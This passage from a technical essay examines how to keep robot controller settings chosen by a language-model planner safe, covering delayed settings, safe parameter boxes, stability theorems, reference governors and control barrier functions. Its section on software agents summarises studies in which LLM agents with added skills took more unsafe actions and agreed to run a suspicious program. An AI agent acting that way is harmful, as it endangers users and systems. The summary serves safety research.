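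Du and Chan also allow for occasional large errors by limiting their probability instead of their size. But a model that sets the gains once a second makes 3,600 choices an hour, so if one in a thousand is badly wrong, the robot receives three or four bad settings an hour. Testing can miss these errors because, as Du and Chan note, a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The model may choose a safe setting in a test and a different one in the same situation later.

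### Settings that arrive late

A large model also takes time to answer, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. In Du and Chan's description, the parameters are based on measurements taken when the model was called, and the controller keeps them until the next answer arrives. If the model takes one second to answer and is called again immediately, each setting is based on measurements that are one second old when it takes effect and two seconds old when it is replaced. If a call fails, the controller keeps the old setting for longer.

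Suppose the mobile robot is driving at 1.5 m/s with 4 m clear ahead. Its planner takes a second to choose v = 2, T = 1 and b = 2, a setting that needs 3 m to stop and so was safe for the 4 m the planner measured. By the time the setting arrives, only 2.5 m is left. The robot drives 2 m before it next reacts, brakes over the last half metre and hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Checking the setting against a new distance measurement when it arrives would prevent the collision, but checking it against the planner's original measurement would not.

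Delay matters for robot arms because a stiffness that suits free motion can be too high on contact. OmniVIC and CompliantVLA-adaptor both prompt their models to use the highest stiffness in free motion. Suppose the arm touches a rigid surface while its setpoint keeps moving into it at 0.1 m/s. The spring force alone reaches the 30 N limit in 0.3 seconds at 1,000 N/m, and in one second at 300 N/m. OmniVIC's model chooses a new setting about once a second, and CompliantVLA-adaptor's does so about every half second. The force can therefore exceed the limit before the model responds to the contact.

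CompliantVLA-adaptor leaves unexpected contacts to the fast controller, which checks the force 1,000 times a second and lowers the stiffness without waiting for the model. Zhang and colleagues say the model's delay affects only how often the suggested stiffness changes. This division of work is sensible, but it covers only what the fast controller measures, and a force sensor can't detect that the arm is about to hit something.

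A smaller model reduces the delay. Zarrouki and colleagues' network chooses new weights every 0.02 seconds, during which a car at 80 m/s travels 1.6 m. If the choice took a second, the car would travel 80 m in that time, possibly into the next bend.

A slow planner has the advantage that it cannot switch settings rapidly. But one change a second is still too fast for some systems. Branicky's two settings, for example, needed a dwell time of about 1.15 seconds.

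### Harmless skills in software agents

Studies of software agents have found a related problem with combinations of capabilities. A "skill" there is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that a language model can use to carry out computer tasks. These studies do not involve continuous parameters, so they provide no evidence about how often a robot's in-range settings are unsafe together.

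*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,520 skills from a public registry for ten dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet, which together could leak private files. On their own, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained at least one. A human reviewer who could see two language models' verdicts checked 200 of the matches, and the results suggest that about 18% of all matches were real risks. In a separate test, six language models were asked to download and run a suspicious program. Installing a risky pair of skills gave an agent the means to do harm but did not make these models more willing to do it, since they agreed to do so in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills installed.

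Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, did find more unsafe behaviour when they added harmless skills. They gave five language models harmful requests from three sets of tests, one involving household robots. Adding skills written for legitimate tasks raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by 10.3 percentage points on average. It also raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points. The result may differ because they supplied skills that matched each request, and randomly chosen skills led to fewer unsafe runs. They then had a language model revise the skills over 100 rounds, keeping revisions that improved performance on harmless tasks. This raised performance on those tasks by another 9.6 points, but it also raised the share of unsafe runs by 4.9 points. As with the planner rewarded only for speed and few replans, the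 selection did not penalise harm. Checking each action before the agent carried it out reduced unsafe runs in all three sets of tests, but 44% of the household runs with skills still included an unsafe action.

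## Can tighter bounds on each parameter solve the problem?

A designer can shrink the ranges until every combination of values inside them is safe. An ordinary range check can then enforce the new limits, and the protection holds however the planner picks its values, at least while the robot keeps to one setting at a time. But the planner loses the safe settings outside the smaller ranges, and the designer has to show that every combination inside them is safe.

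For the mobile robot with 2 m clear, lowering the top speed from 2 to 1.23 m/s makes every remaining setting safe. The worst one (v = 1.23, T = 1, b = 1) needs 1.99 m to stop. The new bounds form almost exactly the largest safe box, but they contain only about 64% of the safe settings. The excluded 36% include v = 2, T = 0.2, b = 2, which needs only 1.4 m.

Process engineers have separate names for the two kinds of range. *A model-based approach towards accelerated process development* (2022), a study of chromatography, uses "proven acceptable range" for the range of one parameter when the others are held constant. A multivariate version guarantees that all the parameters can vary within their ranges at the same time. The mobile robot's speed range goes up to 2 m/s by the first definition but only to 1.23 m/s by the second.

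### Searching for a safe box

*A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* (2023), a paper on manufacturing biological drugs, uses optimisation to find the lower and upper limits that maximise the volume of the box, the product of all the widths uᵢ − lᵢ, while keeping the predicted results acceptable. The designer can also require the box to contain the normal operating point. The method checks all 2ᵖ corners of a box with p parameters. The total number of constraints is 2ᵖ⁺¹ + 5p + 2, which is 33 for three parameters, 2,100 for ten and over two million for twenty.

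In *Computing solution spaces for robust design* (2013), Zimmermann and von Hoessle use random samples instead, so they need only a simulation that classifies designs as good or bad. They developed the method for car crashes, where engineers want a range for each part of the structure. The algorithm draws random designs from a candidate box, trims the box to exclude the bad ones, expands it, and repeats. A final consolidation phase trims away remaining bad designs. The widths of the finished ranges also show how sensitive the result is to each parameter. According to TUM's *Solution Space Engineering* (2020), the algorithm can handle a crash problem with 100 dimensions.

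But sampling cannot prove that a box is safe. If 100 fresh random settings all pass, a designer can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the box is unsafe. In the PID example, 100 random tests would miss the unstable wedge about 85% of the time.

### How much a box leaves out

The loss can grow quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose n motors share one power supply, and the planner sets the fraction xᵢ of the supply's capacity that motor i may draw. The fractions can't be negative, and the supply overloads if they add up to more than 1, so a setting is safe if

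x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 1.

To find the volume of the safe set, we replace the fractions with running totals: s₁ = x₁, s₂ = x₁ + x₂, and so on. This changes the shape of the set but not its volume. A setting is safe exactly when the totals satisfy 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ ≤ 1. There are n! possible orders for n numbers between 0 and 1, and each order takes up an equal share of the unit cube. The safe set corresponds to one of these orders, so its volume is 1/n!.

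The largest safe box has all its lower limits at zero, since raising them would only make it smaller. Its worst corner has every motor at its upper limit uᵢ, so the upper limits must add up to at most 1. The volume is the product u₁u₂…uₙ, and for a fixed sum a product is largest when its factors are equal. Each limit is therefore 1/n, and the volume is 1/nⁿ. Dividing this by 1/n! gives the share of the safe settings that the box keeps:

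n!/nⁿ.

| Motors | Limit for each motor | Share of safe settings kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of capacity | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.04% |

Volume can exaggerate the practical loss. Cutting each of ten ranges by a tenth removes 65% of the volume but might hardly affect the planner. The middle column is a better guide to the loss. With ten motors, none may draw more than 10% of the capacity, even when the other nine are idle, which rules out any task that needs one motor to draw more. Han and colleagues' ranges for 20 ArduPilot parameters involved the same trade-off.

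### Recovering some of the loss

For the motors, one check on the sum allows every safe setting and blocks all others. If the full condition is unknown or too complicated, the designer can still set limits on pairs of parameters. Harbrecht, Tröndle and Zimmermann do this in *A sampling-based optimization algorithm for solution spaces with pair-wise coupled design variables* because safe boxes are often too small to be practical. They extend the sampling algorithm with rotated boxes, which can follow a slanted boundary more closely. Their *Approximating solution spaces as a product of polygons* (2019) replaces the box with a polygon for each pair.

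Suppose the ten motors form five pairs, and each pair may draw a combined total of up to 20% of the capacity. The allowed region for a pair is a triangle, which has twice the area of the largest square inside it. Pairing therefore increases the allowed volume by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, from 0.04% to about 1.2% of the safe set. That is still small, but a motor can now draw 20% while its partner is idle.

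Another option is to use several boxes and accept a setting if it lies in any of them. With two motors, k well-chosen boxes cover k/(k + 1) of the safe settings, so three boxes cover 75% and nine cover 90%. This works less well with many parameters. For ten motors, covering half of the safe settings would take at least 1,378 boxes, because no box can cover more than 0.036% of them.

The mobile robot has only three parameters, so a second box helps. It could allow speeds up to 2 m/s with T at most 0.49 s and b at least 2 m/s². The worst setting in this box needs 1.98 m to stop. The two boxes together contain about three quarters of the safe settings, and the robot can use its top speed again. A designer could offer them to the planner as two skills, "drive slowly" and "drive fast", each with an ordinary range for every parameter. Masson and colleagues did something similar when they split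 the footballer's shot into left and right.

### When the corners are enough

If moving each parameter in one direction always makes the robot less safe, as with the mobile robot, the designer only has to check the corner of the box where every parameter is at its more dangerous bound.

For feedback controllers, a theorem that Kharitonov published in 1978 can make the check almost as short. The stability of a linear controller depends on the roots of a polynomial, which for the PID example is

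s³ + (kd + a₂)s² + (kp + a₁)s + ki.

The controller is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) explains that when each coefficient varies independently within its own range, every polynomial in the resulting infinite family is stable if and only if four particular ones are. In these four, each coefficient is at the lowest or highest value in its range. From the constant term up, the coefficients follow the repeating pattern low, low, high, high, and each of the four polynomials starts at a different point in the pattern.

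The theorem has a geometric explanation. On the boundary of instability, the controller oscillates at some frequency ω with constant amplitude, so the polynomial is zero at s = iω. Even powers of iω are real and odd powers are imaginary, so at each frequency the family's values fill a rectangle in the complex plane, with the values of the four special polynomials at its corners. If those four polynomials are stable, all four corners move anticlockwise around the origin as ω rises. If the rectangle reached the origin, one of its sides would touch the origin first, with a corner on either side. Moving anticlockwise, those two corners would go in opposite directions and tilt the side. But the sides always stay horizontal or vertical, so the rectangle never reaches the origin.

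In the PID example, each gain affects a different coefficient, so the theorem applies exactly. Checking four polynomials is more than necessary, because the Routh-Hurwitz inequality shows that the whole box is stable if the corner with the lowest kp, the lowest kd and the highest ki is stable. That corner was the one unstable row in the earlier table. Raising the lower limit on kp from 0.7 to just above 0.75 makes the corner, and therefore the whole box, stable. This keeps 83% of the original box but excludes about a hundred safe settings for every unsafe one.

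One parameter often affects several coefficients. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that if each coefficient is a weighted sum of the parameters plus a constant, it is enough to check the edges of the box, where one parameter varies and each of the others stays at one of its limits. With three parameters the box has 12 edges, and with ten it has 5,120, but a faster method avoids checking them all.

### When the corners mislead

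Suppose a robot arm has a "shake" skill that pushes a tool back and forth. The planner chooses the drive frequency ω, between 5 and 15 rad/s. It also chooses the arm's stiffness, which sets the natural frequency ωₙ at which the arm would swing by itself, between 9 and 11 rad/s. With r = ω/ωₙ and a damping ratio ζ, the arm swings

1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

times as far as a steady force of the same strength would push it. With light damping, ζ = 0.05, this gives:

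| Natural frequency (rad/s) | Drive frequency (rad/s) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first four rows are the corners of the box, and none amplifies the motion by as much as a factor of 1.5. The last row is inside the box, where the two frequencies match and the arm resonates. As the drive frequency rises, the amplification climbs to a peak and then falls, so testing only the ends of the range misses the peak. About a third of the box amplifies the motion by a factor of more than three.

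*A Method for Finding a Design Space as Linear Combinations* warns that curvature between the corners can push results past the acceptable limits, so the method also searches the inside of the box for the lowest and highest predicted results. This works only if the search finds the true extremes. A search that follows the local slope can miss the highest result by stopping at a lower peak.

Random tests are a useful addition to corner tests. The chance that twenty random settings include no point with an amplification above three is less than 1 in 2,000. But they have only about a 3% chance of finding the PID wedge, which a corner test finds immediately.

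### How hard is an exact check?

Proving that a whole box is stable can take a lot of computation. Several versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The equations of a robot with several joints form a matrix, and its eigenvalues determine whether the motion dies out. Poljak and Rohn (1993), in *Checking robust nonsingularity is NP-hard*, considered matrices of the form

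A₀ + r₁A₁ + … + rₖAₖ,

where each parameter rᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether every such matrix is nonsingular, meaning that none has a zero eigenvalue. Nemirovskii (1993), in *Several NP-hard problems arising in robust stability analysis*, proved the same for stability when each entry of the matrix has its own range. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add that Nemirovskii's problem remains hard even if only some entries in one row and one column can vary. Checking the edges is not enough for these matrices, because every edge can be stable while a matrix inside the box is unstable.

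Even finding out whether a box contains any stable setting can be hard. *NP-hardness of some linear control design problems* proves this for controllers whose gains must each stay within a given interval.

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so they do not show that a skill with three parameters is hard to check. A matrix for twelve state variables has 144 entries. Nemirovskii's result allows many of them to vary separately, whereas three parameters move all the entries together. Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe a method that decides whether a set of polynomial inequalities has a solution. Stability conditions for linear systems can take this form, so a designer can use the method to check whether the box contains an unstable setting. The work grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but if that number is fixed, the work grows only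 as a power of the number and degree of the inequalities. An exact answer may therefore be practical for three parameters but not for twenty.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis also point out that people routinely solve NP-hard problems in practice, exactly or approximately. For matrices with a separate range for each entry, *A new vertex result for robustness problems* (2007) reduces the number of cases to check from 2^(n²) to 2^(2n), where n is the number of state variables. With four state variables, the number falls from 65,536 to 256, but an arm with six joints and twelve state variables still has about 17 million cases. The check looks for one quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases for every matrix in the family, so a box that passes is also stable under any switching between its settings.

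All these methods need linear equations or polynomial inequalities. Contact with an object, or a motor that reaches its maximum force, can make the methods unusable for a skill, even one with only two parameters.

### How many parameters does a failure involve?

Software testers also have too many combinations to try. A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions have to occur together to trigger a failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of those studies analysed the 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults in those devices, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. Across all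 the software they reviewed, no failure needed more than six conditions.

This requires far fewer tests, because each test covers many combinations. For the program with 20 inputs, one tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of four values would take about 20,000. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

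For continuous parameters, testers must divide each range into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Classes suit this fault because any flow rate below 2.2 exposes it at that altitude setting, so one test value from that class is enough.

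The "shake" skill has no such classes. When the natural frequency is 9 rad/s, a drive frequency of 9 rad/s amplifies the motion ten times, while 12 rad/s amplifies it only 1.3 times. When the natural frequency is 11 rad/s, a drive frequency of 12 rad/s is worse than 9 rad/s. The dangerous values of one parameter depend on the value of the other, so no fixed division of a parameter's range separates safe values from unsafe ones.

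Physical limits can also involve more parameters than software faults usually do. Suppose each of the ten motors draws 5% of the supply's capacity by default and may draw up to 11%. With eight motors at their maximum and two at their default, the total is 98%, so it takes nine at their maximum to overload the supply. Tests that cover every combination of values for any six parameters could miss this. Tests that cover only pairs can also miss the PID instability, since it takes three changes at once.

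Kuhn and colleagues caution that the approach may work less well for real-time software and for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A robot controller is real-time software, and a planner that changes settings during a motion creates such sequences.

A skill with three parameters may not need these shortcuts. Ten values of each parameter, including both limits, make 1,000 settings, and a simulator can run them all. This grid would catch both the PID instability and the resonance, but it could miss a narrower peak that falls between its points.

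## How can the allowed settings depend on the robot's current state?

A fixed range has to be safe in the worst state from which the planner might call the skill, so it also blocks settings that would be safe in other states. Limits that change with the state can allow many of those settings. For the mobile robot, they would need only one measurement, the clear distance ahead. With most controllers, the safe limit depends on several measurements, such as position and speed.

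Suppose a robot moves a tool along a rail towards a wall at x = 1 m. Its "move to" skill accelerates the tool by

x″ = −4(x − r) − 4x′,

where the planner may choose any setpoint r from 0 to 0.95 m. The damping is just high enough to prevent overshoot from rest, so r = 0.95 is safe if the tool is standing still at x = 0.8. But if the tool passes 0.8 m at a speed of 1 m/s, perhaps because a faster skill has just finished, the same setpoint takes it to 1.03 m and into the wall.

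Solving the equation gives the general rule. Let w be the speed towards the wall and d = r − x the remaining distance to the setpoint. If w is at most 2d, the tool does not overshoot. If w is greater, the tool's furthest point is

r + (w/2 − d)·e^(−w/(w − 2d)).

This has to stay below 1, which gives the highest safe setpoint for each speed at x = 0.8:

| Speed towards the wall (m/s) | Highest safe setpoint (m) |
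|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | just under 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.856 |
| 1.5 | 0.406 |
| 2 | −0.355 |

A lower setpoint makes the controller brake harder. When the tool is moving at 2 m/s, only a setpoint below the permitted range would brake hard enough to prevent a collision, so every setpoint the planner can choose leads to one.

### Reference governors

A reference governor is a program between the planner and the skill that changes the requested setpoint (also called the reference) when it would be unsafe. Garone and Kolmanovsky (2021), in *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*, describe it as a safety supervisor for setpoints from a human operator or a higher-level planner.

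The method relies on a set of pairs (s, g), where s is a state and g is a setpoint. A pair belongs to the set if the robot, starting in s and keeping g forever, never breaks a limit. Control engineers call this the maximal output admissible set, and Gilbert and Tan developed much of its theory in 1991. For a given state s, Adm(s) consists of the setpoints g within the permitted range for which (s, g) is in the set.

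With a linear controller, the designer can compute this set before the robot moves. The predicted position at any future moment is a weighted sum of the present position, the present speed and the setpoint. For the tool on the rail, the prediction for 0.6 seconds ahead is

0.663x + 0.181w + 0.337g.

Keeping this below 1 is one linear inequality. At x = 0.8 and w = 1, it requires g to be below about 0.857. Other moments give other limits:

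| Time ahead (s) | Highest setpoint that keeps the tool below 1 m at that time |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.906 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 0.979 |

The setpoint has to satisfy every inequality, so the lowest limit applies. That limit is 0.856, the same value as in the earlier table, and it occurs 0.56 seconds ahead, when the tool is closest to the wall. A governor that checked only every 0.1 seconds would allow 0.857, and the tool would go 0.3 mm too far between two checks. A small safety margin covers this error.

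The list of future moments is endless, but *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) explains how to make it finite. The designer also requires the robot's final resting position to lie slightly inside the limits. Because the controller is stable, the motion dies down, and from some step onwards it can no longer exceed that margin. To find this step, the designer adds the inequalities one at a time and uses an optimiser to check whether any pair that satisfies the list so far could violate the next one. If no pair can, the list is complete.

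While the robot runs, the governor repeats a short search at every control step. If g_old is the setpoint in use and r is the one the planner wants, the governor applies

g = g_old + κ(r − g_old),

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 that keeps the pair (s, g) in the set. With κ = 1, the skill receives exactly what the planner requested, and with κ = 0 it keeps the old setpoint. Each inequality on the list gives an upper limit on κ, and the governor uses the lowest.

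Suppose the tool passes 0.8 m at 1 m/s with a setpoint of 0.8 m, and the planner sends a new setpoint of 0.95 m. The governor moves the setpoint 37% of the way, to 0.856 m, and holds it there for 0.56 seconds while the tool slows down. Once the tool has stopped just short of the wall, 0.95 m is safe, so the governor applies it in full and the tool moves back to 0.95 m. The governor checks the setpoint against a new measurement at every step, so it also catches unsafe setpoints that arrive late from a slow planner.

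Garone and colleagues also describe a binary search for κ. If the controller is linear and the limits are convex, every setpoint between two admissible ones is also admissible, so this search cannot skip over bad values as RVFuzzer's can. In other cases, the governor still applies only a setpoint that has passed the check.

A governor can enforce limits on motor force in the same way. In an example from Garone and colleagues, the controller is u = 0.917(g − x) − 1.682x′ and the force u may not exceed 0.1. When the robot is at rest, the setpoint g can be at most 0.109 from the current position x, and the governor moves it further as the robot follows. A setpoint 0.5 away would require 4.6 times the permitted force.

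With several setpoints, the simplest governor moves them all the same fraction κ of the way to their requested values, so a limit that affects one delays the others too. A command governor avoids this by choosing the admissible combination closest to the planner's request, so it can raise one setpoint further when another is low.

### Governing gains as well as setpoints

*Parameter Governors For Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems With Pointwise-in-Time State and Control Constraints* (Kolmanovsky and Sun, 2004) extended the idea to gains and other controller parameters. At each step, the parameter governor takes a list of candidate values and simulates the robot's motion with each one held constant. It discards the candidates that break a limit and applies the one with the lowest combined penalty for distance from the target and departure from the default parameters. *Approaches to Computationally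 Efficient Implementation of Gain Governors For Nonlinear Systems*, also by Kolmanovsky and Sun, describes the version for gains as a special kind of MPC.

In one of their simulations, a mass has to reach x = 0 under the controller

x″ = −ω²x − ωx′,

and the acceleration may not exceed 1. The governor can choose ω from 0.1 to 11, with 10 as the default. At rest one unit from the target, the controller demands an acceleration of ω², so ω can be at most 1. At a distance of 0.01, the default of 10 is acceptable. A constant ω of 10 performed badly because the motor could not supply the force, and a constant 0.1 was very slow. The governor lowered ω at first and returned it to the default near the target, which kept the acceleration within its limit and was much faster than the constant low gain.

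Adjusting a parameter during the motion can also complete the task much sooner than keeping it at one safe value. In another of Kolmanovsky and Sun's simulations, an electromagnet pulls a mass towards a lock that can catch it only at low speed. Without the governor, the mass arrived 15 times too fast. With a constant offset in the force, it arrived at an acceptable speed but took 400 time steps. When the governor adjusted the offset at every step, the mass arrived at an acceptable speed after 23 steps.

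Under Kolmanovsky and Sun's assumptions, the governor can change gains at every step without causing the switching instability in Branicky's example. It can always keep the current parameters, and the predicted cost of doing so falls until the robot reaches its target. Any change must have a predicted cost at least as low, so the cost keeps falling. The assumptions include an accurate model without disturbances, a safe starting state, and a list of candidates that would each bring the robot to its target if held constant. The list must therefore exclude any gain that is unstable by itself.

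Kolmanovsky and Sun also note that the governor does not have to pick the best candidate, as long as the candidate it picks has a predicted cost no higher than that of the current parameters. A designer could use this rule to check a planner's proposals. The program would simulate each proposed setting from the present state and accept it if the motion respected every limit and its predicted cost was no higher than that of keeping the current setting. This needs only one extra simulation per proposal.

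### Correcting the action beneath the skill

A governor needs a prediction of how the skill will respond to each setting. The designer can instead let the planner choose any setting and correct the skill's motor commands just before the robot carries them out. The usual tool for this is a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It must also satisfy a condition on what the robot can do. In every safe state, at least one action within the robot's limits has to achieve

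h′ ≥ −α(h),

where h′ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but its permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as the margin runs out, so h never becomes negative. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* is one of many recent papers that use such a function in a safety filter. The filter compares the skill's action with the inequality and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

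For the tool on the rail, the obvious margin is h = 1 − x. The filter controls acceleration, which does not appear in h′ = −w, so we apply the rule twice. With α(h) = αh for a constant α, we define h₂ = h′ + αh and require h₂′ ≥ −αh₂. This limits the acceleration to

x″ ≤ α²(1 − x) − 2αw.

The guarantee holds only if h₂ is not negative at the start, which means that w is at most α(1 − x).

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints of this kind in the layer that carries out learned skills in simulated traffic. A high-level policy picks a skill for each vehicle. At every step, a low-level program finds the lowest-cost action that satisfies a barrier condition for each nearby vehicle or obstacle. A neural network sets the cost weights and the constants in the barrier conditions, such as α, based on the skill and what the vehicle observes, but it doesn't change the safety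 condition itself.

The tool shows why this choice matters. Suppose its motor can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The tool is at 0.8 m, moving at 1 m/s, and the skill's setpoint is 0.95:

| α | Speeds covered at x = 0.8 | What the filter does at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 0.4 m/s | does not intervene, and the tool reaches 1.03 m |
| 5 | up to 1 m/s | demands braking at 5 m/s², which the motor cannot supply |
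| 10 | up to 2 m/s | adds a little braking after 0.1 s, and the tool stays below 1 m |

Steady braking at 2.5 m/s² would stop the tool in time, so the middle row fails because of α, not because the tool is moving too fast. The value that works here, α = 10, can fail in other states. At 0.9 m and 0.8 m/s, it requires braking at 6 m/s², although 3.2 m/s² would be enough. Ahmad and colleagues require only that their constants be positive. All the constants here are positive, but whether one is usable depends on the state and the motor.

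Ahmad and colleagues prove that the skills are safe if the barrier constraints hold at the start and the actions keep satisfying them. They do not prove that a vehicle with limited braking and steering always has such an action. They report success and safety rates of at least 95%, better than the methods they compared against. Failures include leaving the road as well as crashing, so we can't tell from the failure rate how often the barrier constraints had no solution.

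A better barrier removes the problem for the tool. If h also subtracts the braking distance,

h = 1 − x − w²/(2 × 4),

full braking keeps h constant whenever the tool is moving towards the wall. The filter then has a permitted action in every safe state, whatever positive value α takes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies this principle more generally by building barriers from sets of states that the robot can remain in using only permitted actions. The tuning constant then sets how early the filter intervenes. At 1, the filter allows the whole margin to disappear in one step, and at 0.1 it allows only a tenth.

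A filter also has a narrower aim than a governor. If the planner chose the unstable PID gains from the earlier example, a position barrier could keep the robot away from the wall but would not stop it from swinging. A governor that checked the gains would reject them. But the filter needs a model of the robot and not of the skill, so it still works if the planner switches to a skill that nobody has analysed.

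### What if the model or the measurements are wrong?

Both methods rely on predictions and let the robot operate right at its limits, so a small prediction error can matter. If the damping on the tool is 3 instead of 4, the governor's setpoint of 0.856 takes the tool to 1.04 m, slightly further than the original request would have taken it with a damping of 4.

When a disturbance has a known maximum size, Garone and colleagues subtract its worst possible effect from each limit. Suppose an unknown force can accelerate the tool by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. At worst, this is equivalent to raising the setpoint by 0.2/4 = 0.05 m. The governor therefore lowers its limit from 0.856 to 0.806, and the planner can no longer use 0.95 even from rest. The designer can treat model errors as a disturbance too, but Garone and colleagues warn that this can be overcautious. *Integrated Adaptive Control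 and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) notes that researchers have studied governors for uncertain systems much less than those with exact models.

Recent work on barriers tries to reduce this caution by learning while the robot runs. The filter in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses current estimates of the unknown parameters, so the set of permitted actions changes as the estimates do. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) enforces safety on an idealised model whose behaviour is known, while an adaptive controller makes the real system follow that model. The filter must leave room for the difference between the model and the real system.

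*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that its parameter estimates become exact only if the motion is varied enough to reveal the parameters, but its safety proof does not depend on this. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) presents a method that does not need varied motion, and claims that the method is almost never more cautious than necessary. Its proofs cover uncertainties that the control input can directly cancel, in systems whose full state is available, and its demonstrations are simulations.

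An accurate measurement of the state may not be available. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025), which speeds up the calculation for nonlinear systems, assumes one, but many robots estimate speed from successive positions. If an estimate of 1 m/s could be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the governor has to assume 1.1 m/s, and the highest safe setpoint drops from 0.856 to 0.791. Garone and colleagues describe governors that track the whole set of states consistent with the measurements, and others that use no measurements at all. Governors can work without measurements because the effect of the starting state gradually fades under a stable controller, but they have to allow for every disturbance that could have occurred.

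A simpler check can restrict the setpoint more than a measurement error does. A governor can use a Lyapunov function, such as the tool's energy ½w² + 2(x − g)², instead of predicting the motion. This energy never rises while the setpoint is constant, so the tool cannot reach the wall if its energy is below 2(1 − g)². At 0.8 m and 1 m/s, the check allows setpoints only up to 0.275 m, because it ignores the energy that damping will remove as the tool moves.

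The basic governor is also cautious because it treats each setpoint as permanent, so it rejects a brief high setpoint even if the planner will lower it in time. An extended command governor relaxes this restriction by adding a change to the setpoint that fades away. According to Garone and colleagues, it responds faster and can start safely from more states, but takes more computation.

### What if no admissible setting remains?

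A governor that starts with an admissible setpoint always has one available, provided that the model is right and the disturbances stay within their assumed bounds. The earlier check covered the whole future with that setpoint held constant, so keeping it is safe. If the designer has simplified the set to save computation and the search finds nothing, the governor can still safely keep the last setpoint until the search succeeds again.

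A skill may start in a state where no allowed setting is safe. For example, when the tool is at 0.8 m and moving at 2 m/s, no setpoint from 0 to 0.95 m keeps it away from the wall. A robot can get into such a state when one skill hands over to another, when someone pushes it harder than the designer assumed, or when a new obstacle appears. Ahmad and colleagues assume that each safety constraint is satisfied when it is introduced. In their traffic simulator, however, a crashed vehicle stays on the road as an obstacle for two seconds, and the cars behind it may already be too close to stop.

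*Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) describes governors that change the controller's internal state as well as the setpoint, which lets the robot stay within its limits from more states. For a PID controller, this could mean resetting the accumulated error.

The designer has to decide in advance which limits to relax when the robot cannot satisfy them all. In *Prioritization Schemes for Reference and Command Governors*, Kalabić, Chitalia and colleagues relax "soft" constraints, such as a comfort limit on acceleration, to satisfy the others. They also rank the setpoints so that the governor changes the less important ones first.

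The wall is a hard constraint, so the tool moving at 2 m/s needs a fail-safe manoeuvre that does not depend on the planner's settings. Stopping within the remaining 0.2 m requires a deceleration of at least 10 m/s². If the brake is weaker than that, the system could have prevented the collision only before the handover, by refusing to start the "move to" skill at that speed.

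## How can safe settings be found without an exact model?

Governors and barrier functions need equations that predict the robot's motion. For many skills, nobody has accurate enough equations, especially if the robot touches things. A designer can still run the skill on the robot or in a simulator and record what happens. RouthSearch traced its boundary for three PID gains this way. Designers can also use trials to compile a list of approved settings, fit a statistical model of safety, search for a setting that meets a written requirement, or check each of the planner's proposals before use.

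### Choosing from a catalogue

A designer can test complete settings in advance and let the planner choose only from those that passed. Each setting fixes every parameter, so the planner cannot combine values from different settings.

Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) built such a catalogue in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, for an MPC that drives a simulated Volkswagen T7 around racetracks. Each setting consists of five cost weights and two penalties for breaking the MPC's soft limits. They tried 50 random settings, then ran 400 rounds of a search guided by earlier results, including the crashes. A setting failed if the car exceeded a physical limit, such as its maximum combined acceleration, or strayed too far from its line. The search measured position and speed errors separately on straights and in curves, and rejected any setting that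 failed on either.

The team kept the Pareto-optimal settings among those that passed, which no other tested setting beat on one error without doing worse on the other. They then grouped similar settings and kept the centre of each group, which left 26 entries. For anyone copying this step, the tested setting nearest the centre is a safer choice than an average, because an average of safe settings can be unsafe, as in the earlier example where the midpoint between two stable sets of PID gains was unstable.

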